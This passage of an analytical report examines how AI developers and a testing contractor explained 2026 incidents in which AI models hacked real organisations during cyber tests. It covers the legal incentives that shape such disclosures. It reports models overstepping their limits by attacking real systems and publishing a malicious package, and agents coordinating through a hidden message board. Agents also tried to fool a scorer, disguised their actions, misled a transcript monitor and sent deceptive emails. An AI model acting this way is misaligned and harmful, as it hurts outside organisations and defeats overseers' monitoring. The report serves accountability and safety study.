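Each company would also hold evidence that could help its opponents. The developer has the records of its two earlier tests, the contractor has its maintenance log, and the supplier has the drafts of its notes to customers. Sharing a privileged analysis with another company, particularly an opponent, can end the privilege. Courts make an exception for parties with a common interest, but three companies that had just blamed one another in press statements might struggle to claim one, which could make it legally riskier for them to exchange findings.

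Contracts can also force companies to disclose what they find. The payment card industry requires a certified investigator to examine breaches of card data and share the results with its standards council. After its 2013 breach, the retailer Target accepted that people suing it could obtain the findings of that investigation, but it kept confidential a second investigation run by its lawyers. An AI developer and its contractor could agree to a similar independent investigation before they start testing.

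### The case for privilege

Legal privilege can encourage candour. An engineer who skipped a check may admit it to a lawyer but not in an email that an opponent could read in court. The lawyer can then tell the company to resume the checks. This works only if the advice reaches the engineers accurately, and investigators complained that lawyers often garbled technical recommendations.

Lawyers also have reason to distrust early written guesses. One described a chief executive who immediately concluded that attackers had got in through the IT director's computer, but timestamps later showed that the intrusion had begun before they compromised that machine. In an article about the pressure on privilege, Brown, Toledano and Sainati (2024) add that growing litigation and regulation increase the risk to victims of cyberattacks. They cite the efforts of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC)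 to get information from Covington & Burling, a law firm that had suffered an attack.

Companies also have some protection when they make repairs. Under US Federal Rule of Evidence 407, an opponent generally can't use a later safety measure to prove that a company was negligent or its product defective. If the contractor started checking its network every day, the wholesaler generally couldn't use that change to prove the contractor had been negligent before.

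But the rule covers measures a company has taken, so it might not protect a report that recommends nine repairs if the company made only three. It also limits what a court may hear at trial, not what opponents can demand during discovery. And a court can admit evidence of a repair for other purposes, such as proving who controlled something when the parties dispute it, as companies in a shared incident may well do. If the developer installed an emergency stop in the contractor's network, the wholesaler might use it to argue that the developer could have controlled the test all along.

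### Proposed reforms

Schwarcz and colleagues want companies to be able to investigate and repair without creating evidence against themselves. They propose a new privilege for work done in response to a cyber incident, whether or not a lawyer takes part. Companies would keep this protection even if they shared their findings with insurers, regulators or business partners. A rule modelled on Rule 407 would protect the repairs.

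In return, companies would have to disclose standard information about serious incidents. A more ambitious version would collect logs and disk copies separately from the company's investigation, so that regulators and people suing the company could still use them.

The new privilege could protect careless companies, and Woods and colleagues acknowledge that consumers and shareholders would find it harder to win damages. For this reason, Schwarcz and colleagues would exclude security audits conducted before a breach, which earlier proposals would have covered. They found little evidence that fear of disclosure discourages companies from conducting such audits.

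The Sedona Conference's *Commentary on Application of Attorney-Client Privilege and Work-Product Protection* (2019) weighs the arguments for and against disclosure. Schwarcz and colleagues report that the Conference, a legal research group, proposed a weaker privilege that opponents could overcome if they had a substantial need for the material and no other way to get it. This would help some victims but leave companies less certain about what they could safely write.

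Mandatory disclosure also has a weakness, because a company that reports on itself still chooses much of what information to collect. Legislators might also grant the privilege without the duty to disclose, which could make matters worse for everyone except the companies.

Insurers could make a smaller change without new legislation by asking for written reports on minor incidents that are unlikely to reach court, as Woods and colleagues suggest. Most cyber incidents never lead to a lawsuit, so lawyers may often be protecting clients from a fairly small risk.

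### The inquiries into AI companies

Legal risk is less remote for the AI companies involved in the 2026 incidents. The official actions below followed the intrusion into Hugging Face by OpenAI's models. *Don't Let 'Misaligned' and 'Rogue' Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists most of them.

| Official body | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Investigation of risks to consumers | OpenAI, Anthropic and other companies |
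| US Senate subcommittee | Investigation | OpenAI |
| California attorney general | Investigation and subpoena | OpenAI |
| Alabama attorney general | Investigation | OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman |
| Montana attorney general | Investigation | OpenAI |
| Florida attorney general | Request for a temporary injunction | OpenAI |

Nguyen and colleagues also mention a coalition of state attorneys general, but they cite a letter about federal AI regulation rather than an announcement of an investigation. OpenAI also faces the lawsuit Kovacs reported over its agents' attacks.

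The FTC confirmed its investigation on September 30, according to Associated Press' *FTC is investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over possible risks to consumers* (2026). It was preparing to request documents and testimony from executives, according to Slashdot's *FTC Is Investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and Other AI Companies Over Product Risks* (2026). Many of the lawyers whom Schwarcz and colleagues interviewed saw little point in cooperating with the FTC, because they thought it either was too understaffed to prosecute or would punish companies no matter how much they helped. AI companies' lawyers may take the same view and volunteer as little as possible, though a formal demand would be harder to resist.

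The FTC also plans to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026). If regulators can obtain an outside reviewer's notes, a developer's lawyers may want to limit what the next reviewer sees or writes.

So far, any effect of legal caution on AI companies' disclosures is only inferred from what happens after data breaches. Nguyen and colleagues write that nearly everything known about the Hugging Face intrusion comes from a few sources, mostly the companies involved. Legal caution may explain some gaps in the record, but companies also withhold details to protect trade secrets or because their engineers haven't finished investigating. OpenAI published a technical report, and METR and the research group Redwood Research published another. By contrast, many of the breached companies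 in the interviews didn't even have a written report to share with their insurers.

The official inquiries could eventually provide more direct evidence, such as the contracts that set the scope of outside investigations. Drafts from before and after the lawyers' edits would reveal more, but the companies would probably claim privilege over them.

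## What did four AI developers and their testing contractor say about one fault?

In 2026, AI models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google broke into real organizations' computer systems during security tests. All four developers had used test environments from Irregular, an Israeli company that measures how well unreleased AI models can hack. The environments were connected to the internet, although Anthropic and OpenAI had understood that they weren't. The case resembles the invented pharmacy one, except that the contractor worked for four competing developers, so five companies had to explain the same open network.

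The tests were capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a fictional company's network and find a hidden piece of information, the flag. Some models that couldn't reach or solve their fictional target searched the internet and attacked a real organization instead.

### Who found out, and who told whom?

Anthropic began reviewing its test runs after OpenAI announced on July 21 that its own models had broken out of a test and into Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that three Claude models had entered the systems of three organizations in the 141,006 runs reviewed. In September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January.

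OpenAI (2026) reported its own incident on August 4, and Meta confirmed one the next day. Google waited until September, when it confirmed a *Wall Street Journal* report that its Gemini models had hacked three companies in May (Kerns, 2026, *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry*).

Irregular gave its account in stages. It answered some questions for Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company published a post in mid-August and confirmed more after Google's announcement. *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Dan Lahav, spoke about the fault in November.

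| Date in 2026 | Event | Who learned of it | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 enters a third party's systems | Nobody at Anthropic until August or later | Anthropic |
| April | The earliest of the three incidents Anthropic reported in July | Nobody at Anthropic until July | Anthropic |
| May | Gemini enters three companies' systems | Irregular says it told developers in late July | Constantin |
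| Early July | A Meta model changes a real website's database | Unclear when Meta found out | EconoTimes |
| July 23–24 | Anthropic stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| July 27 | Anthropic notifies its contractor and the victims | Irregular and the organizations Anthropic could reach | Anthropic |
| July 29 | Irregular notifies OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| July 30 | Anthropic publishes its account | The public | Anthropic |
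| August 4–5 | OpenAI publishes its account and Meta confirms an incident | The public | OpenAI, Martin |
| September 9 | Anthropic discloses the January incident | The public | Anthropic |
| September 18 | Google confirms its incidents | The public | Constantin |

The accounts differ over who raised the alarm. Constantin reports that Irregular told the developers in late July, and the headline counts all four of them. Anthropic says it told Irregular. Both could be roughly right if Irregular then told the other three, which would fit OpenAI's date. Irregular's mid-August post, *Addressing Recent Incidents*, also describes the company acting after "working with one of our customers on the issue". The headline is therefore probably wrong to include Anthropic among the developers that Irregular alerted.

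Google's place in the timeline is harder to explain. On August 7, Irregular declined to tell Martin whether the fault had affected any other clients. If Irregular had already told Google, it knew the answer, though it may have owed Google confidentiality. About a week later, Irregular wrote that it had timed its post to follow comments from "all relevant customers", but Google did not comment publicly until about a month after the post. In the same post, Irregular referred more accurately to "some of the relevant parties" finishing their disclosures.

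In November, Lahav said that the isolation controls had not been configured for the tests and that Irregular had corrected this the same day. He most likely meant the day Irregular learned of the problem, not the day it began, because models had reached the internet through Irregular's environments since January and nobody noticed for about six months. By Anthropic's dates, Irregular learned of it on July 27, which would fit its earlier statement that it had resolved the issue before anyone disclosed it.

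### One fault or several incidents?

Irregular wrote that the companies' disclosures were "not materially separate incidents" because the issue came from a single evaluation scenario. Irregular's engineers had invented a company name that turned out to match a real web domain, and some models attacked the real site.

That explains only part of what Anthropic found. Anthropic had reported that each of its three incidents used a different scenario, and only one involved the matching name. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public library, and 15 outside systems installed it. In the third, an internal research model attacked an unrelated company after its own target went offline. The four developers may have shared one open network, but checking names more carefully would have prevented only some of the attacks.

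The computer scientist Alan Woodward said in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*, "A shared root cause is not the same thing as a single incident." The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm involving AI, has separate entries for the attacks by Anthropic's research model and Meta's model.

Woodward also noticed that Irregular gave three explanations for the matching name. It blamed human oversight, said that the real domain was not widely known, and pointed out that new domains can appear after engineers design a test. Each of these causes would need a different fix. Irregular promised to keep rechecking its fictional names, which would mainly help if the real domain was new.

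The companies also described the open network differently. OpenAI called it a misconfiguration, while Anthropic called it both a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding between us and our evaluation partner". If an engineer chose the wrong setting, someone should check it before each test. If Anthropic and its partner had different ideas about whether the test needed the internet, they should agree on the design in writing, and Anthropic shares responsibility for not having done so.

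Irregular's post fits either explanation. The company described the access as unintentional but defended internet access in general as "at times critical" for realistic tests. TechRepublic's *AI Security Test Targeted Real Companies After a Naming Error* described the models as operating with "permitted internet access". Irregular promised to document each test's setup and assumptions more clearly with its customers, which would address a misunderstanding.

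In November, Lahav mentioned time pressure, another possible contributing failure. Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. If its customers set those deadlines, they share responsibility for that failure too.

### What the companies claimed and admitted

The table applies Benoit's image repair categories to each company's main statements. It also lists what each company admitted about itself, since a statement can be both defensive and candid.

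| Company | Statement | Image repair category | Admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Irregular | No sandbox escape or "sophisticated cyber action" | Minimization | Left internet access on unintentionally |
| Irregular | Missed the matching name through human oversight; domain not widely known | Accident and defeasibility | Its background check failed |
| Irregular | The real site lacked common security practices | Shifting the blame to a victim | None |
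| Anthropic | Closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, and unlike OpenAI's case | Differentiation | Neither company had checked the network or watched the tests closely enough |
| Anthropic | Will approach the fixes "as if the responsibility were ours alone" | Corrective action | Some fixes are its own job |
| OpenAI | A misconfiguration let the models out; no sophisticated escape | Shifting the blame and minimization | Its own approach to outside testing needs a review |
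| Meta | A test environment was misconfigured | Shifting the blame | No specific failure of its own in the coverage |
| Google | Confirmed the press reports | Too little detail to classify | Its models did enter the systems |

Irregular was right that no model had escaped from a sandbox (a closed test environment), because the network was already open. Whether the attacks were sophisticated depends on whether the word refers to technique or effort. The hacking techniques were mostly basic, but Mythos 5 spent more than a thousand steps trying to open the account it needed to publish its package. Martin noted that Irregular's description was hard to reconcile with the "extensive lengths" Anthropic had reported.

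Irregular deserves credit for some admissions. Its co-founder Omer Nevo told Calcalist, "We still have a lot to improve," which became the article's headline. Irregular's post also says whether affected third parties had been notified, although The Record complained that it did not.

Irregular also said that such incidents occurred in fewer than one in 10,000 advanced simulations. This is consistent with Anthropic's figures of six runs in 141,006, or about one in 23,500. But at that rate, a developer that runs so many tests should still expect some attacks, and people at the attacked companies have not agreed to take part.

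Anthropic's July statement was more generous. It listed things both companies could have done, such as checking every route to the internet and monitoring the tests live. It also cited the engineering practice of "blameless" reviews, which look for causes without trying to find someone at fault. In Benoit's scheme, however, Anthropic's offer to fix everything is corrective action rather than mortification, because Anthropic did not say it had caused everything.

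The same post praised OpenAI for publishing its report, then explained why Anthropic's incidents were "otherwise quite different". Anthropic said that it had discovered its incidents itself, that its models had used an open path, that the failure was mainly operational, and that its newest model had stopped after realizing its target was real. Each difference favoured Anthropic, but by September its own researchers had undermined the last two claims.

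Reporters repeated the operational explanation. Fortune (2026) attributed the models' internet access to a misconfiguration by Irregular. In a correction to *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*, Axios wrote that, according to Anthropic, the models did not "escape". Both were accurate about how the models got online, but readers could easily conclude that only the network needed fixing.

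### How Anthropic changed its diagnosis

On July 30, Anthropic said the incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure. The models had been told they had no internet access, so it was "arguably" reasonable for them to treat real systems as simulated. But Anthropic also said that Mythos 5 had fallen short of ideal behaviour and that the company would do more training in this area.

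A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) described a failure of operational security and two alignment issues. The models had used motivated reasoning, interpreting evidence in ways that let them carry on, and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic still called this diagnosis preliminary.

On September 9, it withdrew part of its July explanation and conceded that it had relied too heavily on the models' own statements to describe what they believed. It now thought Mythos 5's reasoning was biased towards treating the internet as a simulation, despite considerable evidence that it was real.

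Most of the new evidence came from resampling. Researchers went back to a chosen point in the transcript, a record of everything the model had written and done. They edited what the model could see, let it continue and counted how often it behaved differently.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Could Mythos 5 recognize a real system? | Evidence shown in isolation, versus during the incident | Judged real 79% of the time, versus 1% |
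| Did stronger evidence stop it? | Before it committed to publishing the package, with and without added signs that the internet was real | It mentioned a possibly real target far more often (88% versus about 11%) but acted outside the test about as often (roughly 45%) |
| Did a reminder of the rules stop it? | Reminder immediately before the next step, versus three steps earlier | Stopped 90% of the time, versus 40% |
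| Was the research model's decision to stop typical? | Replays from the moment it recognized a real company | Stopped in 5.5% of replays |

Mythos 5 stopped using its original route to publish the package when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet. Anthropic was worried that nothing less explicit had worked.

In its July post, Anthropic cited the research model's decision to stop as a reason for cautious optimism and suggested that more advanced models might behave better. This was the most reassuring part of the post, but the replays indicate that the model may have stopped by chance.

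Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, correctly described its target as a real company in its reasoning but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real made no difference. A notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it engaged with the site from about 69% to 23%, and a stronger instruction reduced this to zero. A developer fixing both models would therefore have to improve how the first weighs evidence and how Opus 4.7 checks for permission.

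Anthropic also built new tests to see whether other models would do the same. An automated auditor simulated a realistic internet and gave each model a capture-the-flag task that it could solve only by going outside the stated limits. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. The newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33% of runs, but the older Opus 4.7 did so in 22%, so newer models were not consistently safer in these tests.

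These percentages are poor estimates of how often the models would cause harm in ordinary use, because the auditor was trying to provoke bad behaviour. The models also took severe actions only when their reasoning correctly described the environment, or the people in it, as fake. The large gap between Mythos 5 and the others is more informative than any single figure.

Anthropic found no definite cause in the model's training, but it regretted one training decision. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of which practised on tasks designed to teach it appropriate limits, such as accepting failure when a task is impossible. Employees found the other version more usable, and Anthropic released that one after its alignment tests showed only a small decline. Anthropic now calls leaving out those exercises a mistake, which it could not have discovered by investigating Irregular's network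 settings.

### The incident the first review missed

Anthropic's July review covered transcripts from tests in which it thought Claude could have had internet access. It relied on an AI agent to find them, partly because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. The agent missed a set of transcripts from other tests with internet access. Anthropic found these in August while gathering material for METR, which it had asked to do an independent review.

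One of those transcripts contained the January incident. An early version of Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its own target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration in Anthropic's software stopped it from quitting. It tried to give up seven more times. It also broke into an outside organization's machine and read one person's private information. One of the faults was therefore in Anthropic's own software, and if the model had been able to quit, the test might have ended before any harm occurred.

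Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts from tests and training. An initial scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The review found the same four incidents and no other incident as serious. This search was much broader than the first, but it still relied on an Anthropic model to detect misconduct by other Anthropic models.

On August 10, Congressman Greg Casar led a letter to Anthropic asking about the first review. Anthropic replied on August 24. In a second letter, dated September 2, Casar (2026) called the reply insufficient and asked whether Anthropic could affirm that there had been only three incidents. A week later, Anthropic announced the fourth. It did not say when it had identified that incident, so it is unclear whether it already knew about it when it replied to Casar.

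Casar also complained that Anthropic had not released its logs or shared the results of its follow-up experiments. The September post contained many of those results and a public transcript of the Mythos 5 incident. Anthropic had promised in July to release the transcript within a week.

He asked whether anyone at Anthropic or Irregular had noticed unexpected network traffic before July 23, and who was responsible for reviewing the network logs. The question remains important because, although Anthropic had said that neither company knew about the misconfiguration, somebody could have seen the traffic without realizing what it meant. METR agreed in September to investigate all four incidents and may be able to find out.

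### What was repaired, and when?

Anthropic had already made many of its repairs before it revised its diagnosis on September 9.

| Timing | Repair | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| July 23 | Stopped all cyber tests | Immediate danger |
| By August 31 | Software that blocks escape attempts as they happen and alerts a person | Monitoring |
| By August 31 | Stronger isolation for high-risk internal tests | Network |
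| By August 31 | Rules for outside testers: check the network every time, state the limits, confirm the task is solvable, monitor live | Network, instructions and monitoring |
| By August 31 | Paused higher-risk training tasks for several weeks to add monitoring | Training |
| Announced September 9 | New pre-release tests based on the incidents | Model behaviour |
| Announced September 9 | More alignment training, and work on monitors that a model's reasoning can mislead | Model behaviour and monitoring |

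The operational repairs came first, but Anthropic also worked on the models despite the July diagnosis. Some of that work began before the incidents. In April, Anthropic froze changes to its training tasks for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the tasks. It thinks improvements in training may explain why its newer models show less biased reasoning, although it was not tracking that behaviour closely at the time.

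The later investigation revealed that an existing safeguard was weaker than it looked. Anthropic tested a monitor that reviews transcripts after the fact, and it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions. The model's repeated statements that everything was simulated had misled the monitor too. When researchers removed those statements, it flagged about half. If Anthropic had continued to accept the model's explanation, it might not have discovered this weakness.

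In August, Anthropic also said that its internal security had not contributed to the July incidents. This may be correct if "security" means protecting its own computers. But Anthropic acknowledged in the same post that its security work had missed third-party tests "above all", and that it had generally checked only a sample of test transcripts. Both failures contributed to the incidents, whichever department was responsible.

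### Was this just scientific updating?

Anthropic's diagnosis may have changed simply because the company learned more. It described its July account as its current understanding and promised to update it. It was already discussing an outside review with METR before Casar wrote his first letter, and its August reply to him described follow-up experiments. If it had only wanted to protect its image, it could have stopped much earlier, but it eventually published results that made its model, testing and training look worse.

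However, some of the evidence against the July diagnosis was already available in July. Anthropic's first post quoted Mythos 5's reasoning that publishing the package on the real internet would be "NOT okay". The model then convinced itself that the internet wasn't real. Even without new experiments, Anthropic could have been more careful about calling the models' beliefs arguably reasonable.

The July claims that later proved weak also made Anthropic look better. Honest early mistakes should sometimes make a company look worse than it deserves. Anthropic made two mistakes of that kind in September, when it overstated how long the malicious package had been available and how many systems the research model had entered. It corrected both the next day. The mistakes in either direction are too few to establish a pattern.

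Outside events could also have influenced the investigation. OpenAI's disclosure prompted the first review, gathering transcripts for METR exposed the fourth incident, and a British test provided more evidence about Mythos 5 in early August. The published posts don't show how much Anthropic would have learned without these events.

The record suggests that Anthropic sincerely changed its view after a first statement that was too favourable to the company. The statement did not end Anthropic's investigation, as blame-shifting might have done, but it left the public with an incomplete diagnosis for about six weeks. An investigation plan from late July would be better evidence. If the plan already included the alignment experiments, the early framing probably had little effect on what Anthropic studied.

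The framing may have had more effect on how people understood the other companies' incidents. On September 19, ten days after Anthropic's revision, *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies* (Moon, 2026) attributed Google's case to a misconfiguration by its testing partner. Constantin called the events a failure of containment and said that a model behaving aggressively in an exercise was doing what the exercise required. Anthropic had just shown why a developer should test such a claim, though it may be true of Gemini. Meta reviewed more than 10,000 records of its model's activity, according to EconoTimes, so it had material for a similar study.

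### When the internet was supposed to be on

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, also had an incident in late July. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) explains that it had deliberately given the models internet access and disabled some safety filters to see what the models could do under realistic conditions.

The models still attacked people outside the test. *UK AI tests find Claude & GPT-5.6-Sol rogue actions* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 122 runs with seven models. OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two of them. Mythos 5 was involved in the most serious one, in which an agent invented online identities, sent deceptive emails to real developers and tried to get malicious code into a real software project. *Incident Report* (Willison, 2026) quotes AISI as saying that the attempts had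 failed and that it knew of no real-world harm.

AISI's instructions listed the networks the models could attack and several systems they could not, but didn't explain how the models could use the internet. AISI identified this omission as a possible contributing cause. Its security team noticed unusual data transfers on July 28, three days after the test began, and contained the activity within about an hour. The Record contrasted AISI's report, which counted the incidents, named the models and gave detection times, with Irregular's.

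Repairing only Irregular's network would have done nothing about this kind of test. Anthropic believes that its own four incidents would not have happened on a properly closed network, and it is probably right. But some tests need the internet, as do many of the jobs people give to AI agents. In the invented calculation, this is the case where a developer repairs its network and later opens it on purpose.

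Clearer instructions would help, but Anthropic's experiments suggest they might not be enough. A reminder of the rules usually stopped Mythos 5 if it came immediately before the next step, but lost much of its effect within three steps. Some of the incidents lasted more than a thousand steps. A model that works for that long needs to keep following its rules throughout, and someone needs to be able to stop it when it doesn't.

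AISI's test of Mythos 5 also began on July 25, the day after Anthropic identified its three incidents, one of which involved that model. Anthropic's posts do not mention warning AISI that weekend. One day would have been very little time to understand the transcripts and contact every tester, but a brief message that Mythos 5 had attacked real systems would have been useful to AISI, which was about to give the model internet access, whether or not the cause was operational.

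Later guidance still focuses on the test environment. In October, American security agencies published voluntary recommendations for securing test environments and for independent testing, according to CyberScoop's *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* (2026). Irregular has promised a white paper on running cyber tests safely, including standards for internet access, but by early November it had not announced a publication date.

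## What did the explanations of the Hugging Face intrusion leave out?

The intrusion into Hugging Face, which prompted Anthropic to review its own tests, has an unusually detailed public record. OpenAI, Hugging Face, a software supplier and two outside research groups have all published accounts. OpenAI ran the test itself, so it had no contractor to blame, but it could still blame a supplier's software, an experimental model and the special test conditions.

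### How the agents got in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. One was an unreleased research model trained to be highly persistent, and the other was GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on the market. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents, each a copy of one of the two models working on one task, and meant them to work separately and without internet access. The set included 198 tasks that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may be impossible.

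The agents installed software through a shared service called Artifactory, a JFrog product that OpenAI ran on its own computers. Some agents discovered they could use it to leave each other messages. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with Redwood Research, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between July 8 and 13. Agents also used Artifactory to reach the internet, where they found login credentials that Hugging Face users had exposed. About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI wrote in its technical report that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

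Hugging Face detected the intrusion, stopped it and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether its own data was safe. On July 20, while investigating a different alert, OpenAI's staff asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials they had found. Willison (2026) reports in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that Hugging Face replied that it had already cancelled them because of the attack, and OpenAI realized that the attacker was its own model.

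### What OpenAI's staff knew, and when

The agents had started using Artifactory as a message board in May. OpenAI's technical report gives the dates when staff noticed something wrong.

| Date | What staff learned | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around May 26 | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No recorded shutdown |
| June 27 | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network, which responders traced to ExploitGym agents using Artifactory as a message board | Advised that stopping the test was not required |
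| July 5 | Artifactory had crashed, and responders found that an intruder had administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, rebuilt it and restarted the tests on July 7 |
| July 16–17 | Hugging Face had suffered an attack by AI agents | Asked whether OpenAI's data was affected |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual use of internal credentials | Began stopping ExploitGym the same day |
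| July 20 | The credentials matched those used against Hugging Face | Told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |
| July 23–29 | OpenAI's models were responsible | Reported the model family shut down by July 23, then found one more copy, which it shut down on July 29 |

The June 27 decision is the hardest to explain. The responders knew that agents had improvised a message board and were using Artifactory to reach other parts of the network. Yet OpenAI wrote that in early July, the board's existence and significance "were not apparent to leaders" in charge of incident response. By then, at least two groups of employees had seen the board. In August, OpenAI said it was still reviewing how it had handled the early signals.

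The June alert is also easy to miss. OpenAI described it in the body of its technical report but left it out of the table of key events at the end, which does include the July 19 alert. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI's blog post summarizing the report, omits it too. Readers of the post alone will learn that a team saw something in May and that Artifactory crashed in July, but not that responders investigated in between and let the test run.

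### Five accounts of the same event

The table applies the test from the pharmacy case to each account. METR and Redwood had no part in the incident, but their report also has limits.

| Account | Own failures admitted | Left out | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July 16 | Two flaws in how it processed datasets | Its users' exposed credentials, which it may not have known about | Supports it, apart from a guess about the attacker's model |
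| OpenAI, July 21 | A general need for better safeguards in testing | The compromise its staff had found on July 5, and the earlier warnings | Overturns the impression of a well-isolated test |
| JFrog, July 27 | Unknown flaws in its product | Why nobody had found them earlier | Supports it, but fast patching had not stopped the agents |
| METR and Redwood, August 26 | Not applicable | OpenAI's decisions, which were outside the agreed scope | OpenAI's blog post agrees about the agents' motive |
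| OpenAI, August 26 | Weak escalation, and no monitoring of the agents' reasoning in these tests | Why responders let the June test continue | More incidents came out, mostly from May and June |

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) was the most candid of the early statements. The company described its own flaws, said it had fixed them and apologized for the disruption. It admitted that it didn't know which model had attacked it, but wrongly supposed that it was either a hosted model whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an unrestricted open model. Hugging Face also recommended keeping an open model ready for emergencies, which suits its business as a distributor of open models.

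JFrog's *Fast Remediation Is the New Trust Model* (2026) is mostly about how quickly JFrog repaired its software. In an August 5 update, JFrog added that OpenAI had been running a fully patched system less than two days after the first security event. If that event was the July 5 incident, fast patching was not enough to keep the agents off the internet, because they got back on through a flaw that nobody had reported yet, less than two days after OpenAI brought the rebuilt Artifactory online. Willison (2026) reports in *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* that JFrog's release notes eventually listed eight vulnerabilities credited to OpenAI.

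JFrog also stressed that OpenAI had hosted the product itself and that the agents had exploited "an upload credential left behind". Both remarks are accurate and direct attention to OpenAI. Modal, a cloud company, responded similarly after the agents had used one of its customers' systems as a base. Its technology chief told Reuters that a customer had left an access point open to anyone, that "the rogue agent" had used it, and that nobody had compromised Modal's own platform (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). OpenAI's report confirms the last point.

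METR and Redwood found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. The usual explanation, which OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21, was that the models broke in to get the test's answers. But METR and Redwood found that the agents had worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. The agents had read about ExploitGym online and believed that the scorer would check whether they had solved each task in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include that check, so the agents gained nothing from the attack.

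The agents were trying to deceive whatever was checking their work, which changes what needs fixing. A developer that thinks its model was stealing answers might only hide the answers better. About 7% of the transcripts that METR and Redwood examined contained actions that agents had successfully disguised, though the ones they found were small experiments. METR and Redwood relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, and warned that it may have been too charitable to the agents, some of which were copies of itself.

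OpenAI's two documents of August 26 differ slightly on why the agents attacked. OpenAI wrote in the technical report that the agents "looked to cheat by finding the solutions online". It repeated this in the blog post, but added that most agents already had the answer and kept attacking because of the scorer.

### What OpenAI emphasized

OpenAI's accounts repeat a few points that are all at least partly true. One is that the agents escaped by exploiting a previously unknown flaw in another company's product, so no customer could have installed a fix in advance. But the agents didn't need a flaw to build the message board. OpenAI had given many of them the same Artifactory credential, and they used it to leave each other files. They had also reached the internet through Artifactory on May 26, six weeks before the attack. After July 5, OpenAI removed the shared credential, blocked the known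 route and rebuilt the same service, still with a connection to the outside. Emphasizing the unknown flaw draws attention away from these decisions, including the decision to restart.

OpenAI has also stressed that the attack was mainly carried out by a prototype it never meant to release. METR and Redwood's figures support this, since about 95% of the agents involved ran on that model. The other 5% or so ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, and some of these got into Hugging Face's systems and copied private data. On July 28, OpenAI wrote, "No models planned for upcoming release were involved in exploiting Hugging Face." That is accurate only because GPT-5.6 Sol was already out. OpenAI's plan never to release the prototype also did not make the attack any less dangerous for Hugging Face.

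The separate July 19 attack on OpenAI's own systems involved a different internal model. That model was from the same family as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release, but OpenAI said the two were trained differently in the later stages, which shape much of a model's behaviour. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, on the forum LessWrong, criticizes the company for mentioning the connection to Astra only in a subclause. METR and Redwood did not investigate the July 19 attack.

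Third, OpenAI says it had switched off safeguards to test what the models could do. A test of hacking ability would be useless if a filter blocked every attempt at hacking. OpenAI later found that its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise systems during ExploitGym when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. But a developer can watch a model without restraining it. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many models in training but hadn't extended this monitoring to these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. Its researchers had studied the incident before making that estimate, so the monitors might do worse on an unfamiliar incident.

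The testing explanation also doesn't cover how the incident began. In May, the agents that first tried to get around their restrictions were working on a spreadsheet and looking for a missing protein file. Nobody had asked them to hack anything, whatever led them to attack Artifactory. thezvi writes in *What Happened* that the models in training did not have "the excuse" of a cyber test.

Finally, OpenAI has appealed to hindsight. In the technical report, it wrote that "with the benefit of hindsight" some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". In a blog post published the same day, it changed "could have" to "should have", which is a much clearer admission. Hindsight is a fair defence for not predicting an attack on Hugging Face, since no group of AI agents was known to have done anything like it. But the responders of June 27 didn't need to predict the attack. They had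 found agents exploring an off-limits network, and could have stopped the test for that reason alone. The leaders who handled the July incident lacked information that their colleagues already had.

OpenAI had also seen similar behaviour in another model. attacksurfaceai's *What happened* notes that the day before OpenAI revealed its role in the attack, the company reported pausing access to a separate internal model that had got around its controls. The newsletter also cites an anonymous insider who said related incidents had "been happening for a while". One anonymous source is weak evidence, but OpenAI's own timeline of the message board supports the claim.

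### How the account changed

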